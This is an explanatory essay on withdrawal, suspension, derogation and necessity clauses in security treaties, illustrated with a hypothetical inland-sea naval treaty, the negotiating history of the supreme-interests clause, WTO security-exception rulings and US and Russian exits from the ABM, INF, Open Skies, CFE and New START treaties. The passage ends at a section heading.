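# Withdrawal, derogation and emergency clauses in security treaties, and their use in a possible AI treaty

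## What are the legal ways out of a treaty?

Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave permanently. Some also contain an emergency clause, which lets a state suspend some of its obligations during a war or other grave crisis while remaining a member. Withdrawal clauses are standard in nuclear arms control, and emergency clauses are best known from human rights law. The drafters of a treaty limiting AI will have to decide about both. Some governments may refuse to sign if there is no way out, but an easy way out may cause the limits to fail in the kind of crisis that made them worth having.

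The general rules on leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969. It entered into force in January 1980 and has 118 parties, according to the UN's status page. The Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 42, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only under that treaty's own terms or under the Convention. Much of this also applies to states that never joined the Convention, because the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, regards the articles on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances as in many respects customary law, meaning law that binds states through their general practice.

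### One crisis, five legal responses

Suppose five states around an inland sea sign a treaty. Each promises to keep no warship over 1,000 tonnes, to admit inspectors to its naval yards, and never to fire on fishing boats. Some years later, an armed group seizes an oil terminal on the coast of Tavia, one of the five, and the Tavian government wants a warship bigger than the treaty allows.

Tavia could withdraw. *Withdrawal* is a state's lawful and complete departure from a treaty that continues to bind the other parties (older texts call it denunciation). Tavia would announce its decision and then wait through a *notice period*, say six months, during which the tonnage limit would still apply to it. After that, it could exceed the limit, refuse inspectors and disregard its promise about fishing boats. The treaty would still bind the other four states, whereas *termination* would end it for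 everyone.

*Suspension* means that a state temporarily stops performing all or part of a treaty but remains a party. For example, the five governments might agree to lift the tonnage limit for a year but continue inspections. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention would still require Tavia to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Leasing one ship for a short time would probably be acceptable, but adding ten new frigates would be hard to defend.

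*Derogation* is a declared, temporary departure from some of a treaty's obligations in an emergency, under a clause that sets limits on it. Tavia needs no one's agreement to derogate, but the treaty must contain such a clause. Tavia would typically have to announce the emergency, tell the other parties which obligation it was suspending and why, and return to the limit once the danger had passed. The drafters might also have placed the obligation on fishing boats in the treaty's *non-derogable core*, the set of obligations that states may not suspend even in an emergency.

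An *exception* is a clause under which certain conduct, such as action to protect essential security interests, does not breach the treaty. If the inland-sea treaty had one, Tavia could order its ship and maintain that it had been complying all along. It would not have paused any obligations, so there would be no date on which it had to resume normal performance.

### Exit by the treaty's terms or by consent

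In ordinary cases, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Drafters can make the exit clause as strict or as loose as they like. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

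Two default rules matter to a state that wants something milder than full withdrawal. Under Article 44, a state that uses a right to withdraw or suspend must apply it to the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree, so drafters who want partial flexibility must write it into the treaty. Article 58 lets two or more parties temporarily suspend provisions among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights are unaffected, and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If two of the five states on the inland sea agreed to ignore the tonnage limit between themselves, their agreement would surely fail that test, because the ships would be near the other three states too.

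### When there is no exit clause

Some treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56, states are presumed unable to leave such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

This rule applied when North Korea tried, in August 1997, to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty with no withdrawal clause. On 21 August a UN human rights sub-commission voted, by 13 to 9 with three abstentions, for a resolution that criticised North Korea's record and asked it for a report almost ten years overdue. Two days later its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the country was withdrawing. The minister called this self-defence and said no international rule on withdrawal could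 restrict it. The minister also promised that North Koreans would continue to enjoy rights well beyond what the Covenant required.

The United Nations' *Notification de la Republique Populaire Democratique de Coree* (1997) reproduces the letter and the UN's legal answer, which worked through the Convention article by article. The UN lawyers inferred that the drafters had deliberately left an exit clause out of the Covenant, because related treaties had one. States may leave the Optional Protocol, a companion treaty on individual complaints that the same negotiators drew up at the same time, and the convention on racial discrimination, which the General Assembly had adopted a year earlier. The lawyers also argued that the nature of the Covenant implied no right to leave, since the drafters of Article 56 had in mind temporary treaties such as trade agreements and alliances. Nor did they find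 a fundamental change of circumstances, since a critical resolution from a body outside the Covenant did not change North Korea's obligations. North Korea could therefore leave only under Article 54, with the consent of every other party.

The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, came to the same view in *General Comment 26 (61)*, a formal statement of how it interprets the treaty. It also reasoned that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot give them up by withdrawing. On this view, people keep these rights even if the government changes, the state breaks up, or the state later tries to take them away.

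The argument that states cannot leave the Covenant depends mainly on the claim about intentions, which has a weakness. The UN lawyers themselves noted that nobody seems to have raised withdrawal in the long debates over the Covenant, which is about as consistent with an oversight as with a deliberate omission. But an oversight is hard to believe, because the Optional Protocol has an exit clause. The claim about the nature of human rights treaties is weaker on its own, because the conventions on torture, racial discrimination and the rights of the child all let states leave.

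North Korea did not back down, and the Secretary-General left the matter to the other parties. Elizabeth Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, thought it highly unlikely that they would all agree to the withdrawal, and concluded that North Korea remained a party with all its duties, including submitting its overdue report. The Netherlands had earlier considered leaving the Covenant, after two Committee decisions in 1987 that would have forced it to change its social security law. Evatt recounts that its government dropped the idea after receiving a legal opinion that withdrawal was impossible. The rule against withdrawal was enough to stop a government that cared about the law, but it did not secure cooperation from North Korea, which remained bound only formally.

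### Leaving because the other side cheats, or because the world has changed

The Vienna Convention also has grounds for release that do not depend on the treaty's own wording. The most relevant to security treaties is Article 60, on *material breach*, which it defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the victim of such a breach may terminate or suspend the treaty. The rules are more complicated when there are more parties. Suppose inspectors find a 3,000-tonne frigate in the yards of Tavia's neighbour Kellan. If the other four parties agree unanimously, they may suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and Kellan or among all five. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and Kellan.

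That last remedy is of little use here, because a state cannot exceed its naval limits toward Kellan while still observing them toward everyone else. Article 60 therefore has a further rule for treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position, with disarmament treaties as the standard example. Any innocent party may then suspend its own performance toward all the others. Under Article 45, however, a state may lose this right if it knows of the breach and carries on as though the treaty were intact.

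Paragraph 5 of Article 60 exempts from this system provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals. Switzerland proposed it at the 1969 session of the conference. Without it, a state whose captured soldiers were being abused could cite the breach to suspend its own duty to treat enemy prisoners decently. Prisoners who had no part in the breach would then suffer, and each state could use the other's retaliation to justify more of its own.

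A state may also plead under Article 62 that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it signed. The plea can succeed only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the plea for a boundary treaty or for a change that its own breach caused.

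Hungary claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, among five arguments it made in a dispute over dams on the Danube that the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the dams together. Hungary stopped work in 1989 over fears for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water, and in May 1992 it declared the treaty at an end. By then communism had collapsed in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and people knew more about its ecological risks. The Court rejected the claim. It held that the political system was not closely enough tied to a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation to count as an essential basis of consent. It also held that new environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseen, because the treaty had articles that allowed the parties to adapt the project as they went. This is awkward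 for drafters, because better provisions for adjustment make it harder to leave a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed.

### Procedure, and what a state still owes after it leaves

A state that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds must follow Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and normally wait at least three months, whereas Hungary had given Czechoslovakia six days' notice. If no party objects, the state may go ahead. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them can start a conciliation procedure. Article 68 allows the state to revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

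Under Article 70, a state that has left a treaty no longer has to perform it, but keeps the rights and obligations that arose from performance before the exit date. If Tavia leaves without paying its share of last year's inspection costs, it still owes them. Under Article 43, a departing state also keeps any obligations it would have under international law without the treaty.

### Necessity

A government that has no clause to invoke and cannot wait might break the treaty and plead necessity. This plea falls under the law of state responsibility, a separate branch of law that determines whether a state must answer for a wrongful act. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice listed the conditions, all of which a state must meet. A grave and imminent peril must threaten an essential interest of the state. Breaking the treaty must be the only way to protect that interest, and must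 not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the emergency, and it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

Few pleas meet all the conditions on that list. In 1912 a tribunal accepted in principle that the Ottoman Empire could delay paying a debt to Russia if payment would endanger its existence, but found that paying six million francs would not. The Court agreed with Hungary that its natural environment was an essential interest, but rejected its plea because the peril it feared, though serious, was uncertain and had not been established at the time. The Court also found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about.

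Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the state remains a party to the treaty. The Court explained that the treaty may be dormant during the emergency, but the duty to comply returns as soon as the emergency ends. Hungary itself accepted that it would owe compensation. Some treaties rule out the plea altogether. The ICRC's *Necessity (as a defence)*, an entry in the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war, says that humanitarian law leaves almost no room for the plea because states made that law for emergencies.

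### Promises in exchange, and promises owed regardless

The three promises in the inland-sea treaty differ in kind. Tavia keeps its ships small because Kellan does. If Kellan builds a large one, Tavia and the other three states lose most of their reason for restraint. Arms limits are *reciprocal* because each state accepts them in exchange for limits on the others. That is why the law allows all the other parties to suspend the treaty when one cheats, and why a single withdrawal can make a treaty collapse even though it still legally binds the remaining states.

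If Kellan's navy fires on Tavian fishing crews, however, that does not justify Tavia firing on Kellan's crews, who cannot control their navy. Human rights and the humanitarian rules that paragraph 5 protects are *non-reciprocal*, meaning that a state owes them whatever other states do. Article 4 of the ICCPR allows states to derogate from many of its rights, but only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, not in response to another government's violations.

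## How does a supreme-interests clause work, and who judges the emergency?

A state can ordinarily leave a treaty only on the treaty's own terms, so the wording of the withdrawal clause matters. Drafters of arms control treaties have reused almost the same sentence since 1963. This *supreme-interests clause* gives a state the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Because these conditions follow the words "if it decides", lawyers have argued for some sixty years over whether anyone except the withdrawing state may judge whether they are met.

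### The INF clause, phrase by phrase

Article XV of the INF Treaty is a typical supreme-interests clause. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They gave it unlimited duration, so neither side could wait for it to expire.

Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". This phrase reflects an old Soviet position that any country may drop treaty obligations that come to conflict with its supreme national interests. It adds no condition to the right, and makes it hard to argue that a withdrawal needs anyone's permission.

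The phrase "if it decides" gives the judgement to the departing state but does not specify which part of its government makes it. In *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, a US Justice Department memorandum for the White House, Delahunty (2001) argued that the power to end or suspend a treaty belongs to the president. On that view, the president alone can make the judgement for the country.

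The events a state cites must be "extraordinary", and they must already have happened, since the clause covers events that "have jeopardized" the state's interests. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, argued in 2008 that conditions that existed when a state joined a treaty cannot qualify. The law professor Joyner quotes and rejects this view in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2012).

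The events must also be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. For a party to the INF Treaty, a neighbour's new medium-range missiles would meet this condition, but a fishing dispute would not. Tavia, the imaginary state whose oil terminal an armed group has seized, is a harder case. The seizure is unrelated to warship tonnage, but Tavia's remedy is a ship above the treaty's tonnage limit. If a related remedy is enough, the condition excludes very little, because a government can respond to almost any danger with more weapons.

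Article XV does not define "supreme interests". Governments have read the phrase more loosely than its wording, which suggests something close to national survival. *Article IX*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the exit clause in the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), reproduces a statement President Clinton made in August 1995, during the treaty's negotiation. Clinton said that if officials could no longer certify high confidence in the safety or reliability of a critical type of American nuclear weapon, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to use the clause and resume testing. The extraordinary event could thus be a fault in a state's own warheads, even if no other country had done anything.

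A state that decides to withdraw must give the other party six months' notice, including a statement of the events it "regards" as having jeopardized its supreme interests. It does not have to prove its case or accept anyone's ruling on it.

### Moscow, July 1963

The wording comes from the negotiations over the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An American and British draft of August 1962 had listed specific grounds for leaving, including another party's failure to fulfil its obligations and a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty that might endanger the leaving state's national security (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005, *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*). A state that wanted to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The Americans were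 thinking of China, which they did not expect to join the treaty. Some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China began, as it did in 1964.

In July 1963 the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British minister Lord Hailsham brought their draft to Moscow. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no withdrawal clause. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko thought any government might have to consider leaving some day, but that mentioning this in the treaty would make a bad impression on the public. Hailsham sympathised, and said it was hard to talk about divorce while entering a marriage. But he pointed out that both sides already had reservations, the Soviets about French tests and the Americans about Chinese ones, and that without a provision for notice a state might leave suddenly.

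Harriman also had to consider the Senate, where the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records that he suggested calling the withdrawal provision a "duration clause", which sounded less like an escape. It also records that he thought the United States could give up its proposed article on peaceful nuclear explosions if Gromyko accepted a right to withdraw.

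The next day Gromyko produced his own text, which allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances" and did not mention violators. He described withdrawal as simply an exercise of every state's sovereignty, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. George Ball of the State Department doubted that the Senate would approve the text, as the department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records. He thought senators would conclude that the commitment meant nothing if a state could renounce it for reasons unconnected with testing. He added that the Soviets had given roughly the same justification when they resumed testing in 1961.

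Harriman therefore asked on 19 July to replace "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that no state could justify leaving by pointing to a test in the distant past. Gromyko refused, and the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* shows the talks close to breaking down over the point. Gromyko said that no one could restrict a state's right to leave and explain its reasons. Hailsham asked whether any reference to a nuclear event would be objectionable, even if it implied no violation by anyone, and Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!" But he also said that the broader language would cover explosions and that everyone would understand it to refer to them.

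State Department officials gave Harriman a reply to Gromyko's theory in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. They distinguished the *power* to abandon a treaty from the *right* to withdraw from it. They argued that a state always has the power if its supreme interests are at stake, but has the right only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. They warned that the Soviet draft would create a "totally illusory" arrangement that a state could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason.

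On 20 July, Gromyko made a small concession by offering to add that the circumstances must be "related to the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Senior American officials met the next day to discuss the congressional side of the agreement. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) that he found such a clause acceptable with 60 to 90 days' notice and preferred a shorter period to a longer one. A short period would have let the United States resume testing sooner if China tested, but it would have given the Soviet Union the same advantage.

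The last changes were only to the English text. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that Harriman proposed translating the Russian differently, with "subject matter" instead of "contents" and "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances". The difference matters because the treaty's English and Russian texts are equally authentic. An event happens on a particular date, whereas circumstances can build up over decades, so a state that wants to leave because the world has gradually changed has a better argument under the Russian text.

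Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, gives the agreed clause as the House of Commons received it on 25 July. The clause required a withdrawing state to give all the other parties three months' notice, but not to state its reasons. The Americans had obtained a requirement that the extraordinary events relate to the treaty's subject, and Gromyko had obtained the phrases "national sovereignty" and "if it decides" and the omission of any mention of violators. The negotiators had not settled whether the clause created a right to leave, which its conditions could limit, or only acknowledged a right that states already had. When a member of Parliament asked a few days later what the negotiators had agreed about the nature of the extraordinary events, the minister Edward Heath replied, according to Hansard, that the interpretation "must be a matter for the parties concerned". He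 did not say whether he meant the withdrawing state or all the parties.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has the same clause with two additions. A departing state must notify the United Nations Security Council as well as the other parties, and its notice must include a statement of the extraordinary events. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who worked on the treaty for the American and Soviet governments, argue that the drafters made these changes to discourage withdrawals.

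Several governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva asked why the Security Council should be involved in withdrawals. Brazil's delegate objected in February 1968 that the Council's task was to maintain peace and security, not to take part in withdrawals from a treaty. An American delegate answered that it was important for the Council to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the other parties ought to receive an explanation from the departing state itself, and that the statement would help the Council do its work. Brazil also wanted a longer list of acceptable reasons for leaving, but won little support, and the clause passed unchanged.

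Both delegates spoke of discussion and information, and neither claimed that the Council could reject a state's reasons. This fits a modest reading of the additions, under which a departing government must explain itself to the body best placed to respond but need not persuade it.

### Notice periods and extra conditions

Later drafters kept the central sentence with few changes and experimented with the procedure around it. The table follows the treaty texts.

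| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Statement of events | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Art. IV | 3 months | All other parties | No | None |
| NPT (1968), Art. X | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. XIII | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes | None |
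| ABM Treaty on missile defences (1972), Art. XV | 6 months | The other party | Yes | None |
| INF Treaty (1987), Art. XV | 6 months | The other party | Yes | None |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, CFE (1990), Art. XIX | 150 days | The depositary and all other parties | Yes | Conference of the parties within 21 days; separate right to leave over certain arms build-ups |
| Open Skies Treaty on observation flights (1992), Art. XV | 6 months | A depositary and all other parties | No | No supreme-interests test; conference 30 to 60 days after notice |
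| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Art. XVI | 90 days | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes | Duties under other international law continue, especially the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
| CTBT (1996), Art. IX | 6 months | Same four recipients as under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Not yet in force |
| New START (2010), Art. XIV | 3 months from receipt, or later if the notice so specifies | The other party | Yes | The whole treaty ends |

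The depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's records.

Notice periods have sometimes become shorter. The ABM Treaty set six months in 1972 and New START later set three, although both treaties dealt with strategic nuclear forces and had the same two main powers behind them. Six months is the longest period in the table. In that time, a state building a complicated weapon from nothing would hardly have started, but a state with a finished design and an idle factory could be ready on the first day after its withdrawal.

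The CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, came closest to the specific grounds that Gromyko had refused. Besides the usual clause, it let each party leave if another party built up weapons not covered by the treaty's limits on a scale that obviously threatened the balance of forces. Under both the CFE and Open Skies treaties, a notice of withdrawal leads to a conference similar to the one in the 1962 draft. The conference can discuss the withdrawal but cannot stop it.

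A state also cannot use a supreme-interests clause before the treaty takes effect. Koplow explains in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* that Russia could not have relied on the CTBT's exit clause when its parliament acted against that treaty, because the treaty, including the clause, was not yet in force.

### Can anyone overrule the departing state?

Joyner reads the supreme-interests clause as a *self-judging clause*, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. He starts from the wording of the NPT, under which the right to withdraw belongs to "each Party", that party "decides" whether the events are grave enough, and its notice need cover only what it "regards" as having jeopardized its interests. He finds nothing in the negotiating record against this reading, and he cites a history of the treaty by Mohamed Shaker, who concluded that the withdrawing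 state alone decides whether extraordinary events exist. The American government, which had wanted a narrow clause in 1963, told the other NPT parties in 2007 that the treaty gives no one the power to stop a withdrawal on the grounds that the reasons for it are frivolous.

Joyner also relies on state practice. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President Bush cited a "vastly different world" and future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, without pointing to a particular extraordinary event. Joyner notes that no government, including Russia's, disputed the legal validity of these reasons. But silence is weak evidence of what governments think the law is. Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that a new nuclear arms agreement with the United States was probably part of what Russia got in return for the withdrawal, and a government that is getting something in exchange has little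 motive to raise legal objections.

Even on Joyner's reading, a state must act in good faith, as it must in performing any treaty. He takes this to mean that it must be sincere and not use a pretext. Egon Schwelb of Yale Law School held a similar position, though he is sometimes cited for the opposite view. His article *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (1964) was an early legal analysis of the 1963 treaty. As *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes him, he thought the parties could not have meant to abandon the principle that treaties bind, in favour of an "unfettered right" of each state to free itself. Yet he accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself, so long as it decides in good faith. He and Joyner differ mainly in emphasis, since Schwelb treated good faith as a serious restraint and Joyner treats it as the one small qualification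 to a state's freedom.

Bunn and Timerbaev go further than either. They call the right to withdraw "qualified", and hold that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether the stated events really relate to the treaty's subject and endanger supreme interests. They suggest there would otherwise have been little reason to require a statement of events. They have a good historical case as far as the American side is concerned. Washington fought for the link to the treaty's subject so that a state could not leave for any reason it liked, and even Gromyko conceded what the vaguer words were about.

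Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They quote Egypt's delegate in Geneva, who said that withdrawal should not be an "absolute discretionary power" but should depend on something like a treaty violation or a third state's supply of nuclear weapons. According to their notes, he said this in March 1966, about two years before the debate on the final clause. The quote shows what Egypt wanted, but it is poor evidence of what governments later understood "if it decides" to mean.

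Another difficulty with the argument from the Security Council is that the Council would be judging whether the exit was dangerous, not whether the state had a right to leave. The Council can act against a withdrawal that threatens international peace, and Bunn and Timerbaev think it could delay or even prevent one, but this authority comes from the UN Charter rather than the exit clause. The Council could therefore restrain a state with sincere and well-founded reasons if its departure endangered others, but not a state with absurd reasons whose departure endangered nobody. Acting would also require nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that disagreement among those members kept the Council from acting when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003.

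The two readings also differ on procedure. Joyner adopts the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada's argument that a defective notice does not invalidate a withdrawal. Asada compared the notice requirement to the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council. States usually neglect that duty, and no one concludes that the self-defence was unlawful. The argument is persuasive for small defects, such as a notice that fails to reach some parties or does not fully describe the events, but much less so for the notice period itself. If waiting three months were only a procedural duty, a state could leave overnight and at most owe some form of reparation, which would defeat the purpose of the period. Bunn and Timerbaev can also point to the Vienna Convention, under which a state may leave only in conformity with the treaty's provisions.

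No court is likely to resolve the dispute. Müllerson (2001), in *The ABM Treaty*, observed that the superpowers' arms control agreements do not provide for impartial third-party dispute settlement, and thought that in principle they could not. Under both readings, the withdrawing government therefore makes the first decision and, in practice, usually the final one.

### How trade judges have handled a similar clause

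Trade law offers a comparison, because judges there have ruled on a security clause. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), one of the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties, is an exception for security measures. Its most important part lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

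The first WTO panel to interpret these words issued its report in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods travelling by road and rail from Ukraine through Russia to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction over a measure Russia had taken for its own security. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that panels could not review such claims.

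The panel held that it could. It would decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, because it regarded this as an objective fact. Russia could define its own essential security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, but had to do so in good faith. It had to describe the interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and choose measures that were not implausible as a way of protecting them. The panel found that Russia met this test and that its relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014. It held that which side was responsible did not matter for this purpose.

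The next important cases were against the United States, which in 2018 had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint, and panels ruled for all four in December 2022. They held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the United States had not shown it had acted during one. The American government rejected the rulings, saying it had held for over 70 years that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security, and that the disputes would not lead it to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the appeal, so the rulings did not become binding.

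The panels' reasoning is hard to apply to arms control treaties because the two clauses are worded differently. In Article XXI, the panels could read "it considers" as applying only to what was necessary, and decide for themselves whether one of the listed situations existed. In a supreme-interests clause, "it decides that" comes before all the conditions, including the required link with the treaty's subject. A tribunal that applied the 2019 approach to the INF Treaty could probably review little except good faith and plausibility. The American response also shows that even a court with clear jurisdiction does not settle the matter if a powerful state denies that any court may judge its security.

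### A state acting in bad faith

Suppose that Tavia simply wants a larger navy and has no oil terminal in danger. The inland-sea treaty contains a supreme-interests clause with six months' notice, and the Tavian government tells the other four states that pirates threaten its survival, although there are no pirates.

If Tavia's judgement is final, as Gromyko's theory implied, it can invent a pretext and leave after six months. On Joyner's view, inventing a pretext breaks the duty of good faith. But he also holds that other states may question or criticise a decision to withdraw, not veto or overrule it. It is hard to see what practical difference the duty then makes, unless Tavia owes some compensation even though its withdrawal takes effect.

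On Bunn and Timerbaev's stricter reading, Tavia never had the right to leave. It would remain bound after the six months, and its first oversized frigate would be a material breach. Its neighbours could then suspend their own limits and demand entry for their inspectors, whom Tavia would presumably turn away. They might do most of this even after a lawful withdrawal, but the stricter reading also gives them a legal ground for treating Tavia as a violator. That might matter to an ally deciding whether to join sanctions or a shipyard deciding whether to sell Tavia engines.

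The statement of events is more useful to the neighbours if it has to be specific. They can send aircraft to look for pirates, but they cannot check a claim that "the security situation has deteriorated". A plausibility test like the 2019 panel's would catch an invented threat, but it would be less useful against a government that provokes a real crisis and then cites it. Tavia might harass Kellan's ships until Kellan mobilised, then cite the mobilisation as its reason for withdrawing. Unlike the pleas of changed circumstances and necessity, the standard supreme-interests clause is open to a state that helped to cause the trouble, although its drafters could have excluded such states in a single sentence.

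Strict review would also create a problem for honest governments. A state may learn from a spy that its neighbour is secretly building forbidden ships, and be unable to prove it without exposing the spy. Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. An arms control treaty that let a tribunal examine a state's reasons would need some similar protection, but a state with no secret evidence could also invoke it.

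## What happened when the United States and Russia left their arms control treaties?

Since 2001 the United States and Russia have between them left or suspended five major arms control treaties. The United States withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, each time on six months' notice. Russia suspended the CFE and New START treaties, although neither treaty has a suspension clause, and later withdrew from the CFE Treaty.

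| Treaty | Who acted | Stated reason | Notice | Response | What replaced the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | US, 2001–02 | Other states and groups were acquiring missiles and weapons of mass destruction | Six months, observed | Russia called it a mistake and dropped START II | A 2002 treaty on offensive warheads, with no limits on missile defences |
| INF | US, 2019 | Russia's 9M729 missile | Six months, but with immediate suspension | Russia suspended too | Nothing; a Russian moratorium lasted until August 2025 |
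| Open Skies | US, 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights | Six months, observed | Russia left in December 2021 | Nothing; the treaty continues among the other parties |
| CFE | Russia, 2007 and 2023 | NATO's expansion and its failure to ratify a revised treaty | 150 days, both times | NATO states cut off data in 2011 and suspended the treaty in 2023 | Nothing |
| New START | Russia, 2023 | American hostility and the war in Ukraine | None | The US called the suspension invalid and withheld data | Nothing since the treaty expired in February 2026 |

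### The INF Treaty

The INF dispute was about the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher on land. The treaty banned it if it could fly 500 kilometres or more. The United States had accused Russia of violating the ban since at least 2014, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump formally suspends US role in missile treaty with Russia*. The treaty allowed longer test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had used this rule to disguise the missile, flying it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile the treaty banned.

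Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed the launch tube to foreign military attachés. The display could not prove the missile's range, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with an anti-missile site in Romania, whose launchers it said could fire cruise missiles, and with armed drones and target missiles. The United States rejected all of these charges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

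According to Fortune (2019), President Trump announced in October 2018 that he wanted to leave the treaty, but delayed after consulting Chancellor Merkel of Germany and other allies. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, Western officials said by January 2019 that Russia had fielded four battalions of the missile.

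*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) describes two separate legal steps that the United States took on 2 February 2019. It suspended its obligations immediately, relying on the customary rule on material breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause, citing Russia's continued noncompliance as the source of the "extraordinary events" that the clause requires. The United States said the treaty would survive if Russia destroyed all its 9M729 missiles and launchers within the six months. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day, and his foreign ministry blamed the United States alone.

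The suspension removed most of the protection of a notice period, because neither side considered itself obliged to comply after 2 February. The rest of the period was useful mainly for assigning blame and preparing for the treaty's end. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, told Russia to use the six months to return to compliance, but within two weeks he said that the alliance was preparing for a world without the treaty. In March, American defence officials told reporters they planned to test a ground-launched cruise missile in August.

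Leone's *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty* reports that the treaty ended on 2 August and that Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible". On 18 August the United States fired a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile from an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher belonged to the same family as the ones in Romania, which Moscow took as confirmation of its old complaint. The Pentagon answered that the Romanian installation was a different system. The test came only 16 days after the treaty ended, which shows that a legal deadline reveals little about a country's readiness. The United States had started research on such a missile before it gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty did not ban research.

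### Was the INF withdrawal about Russia or China?

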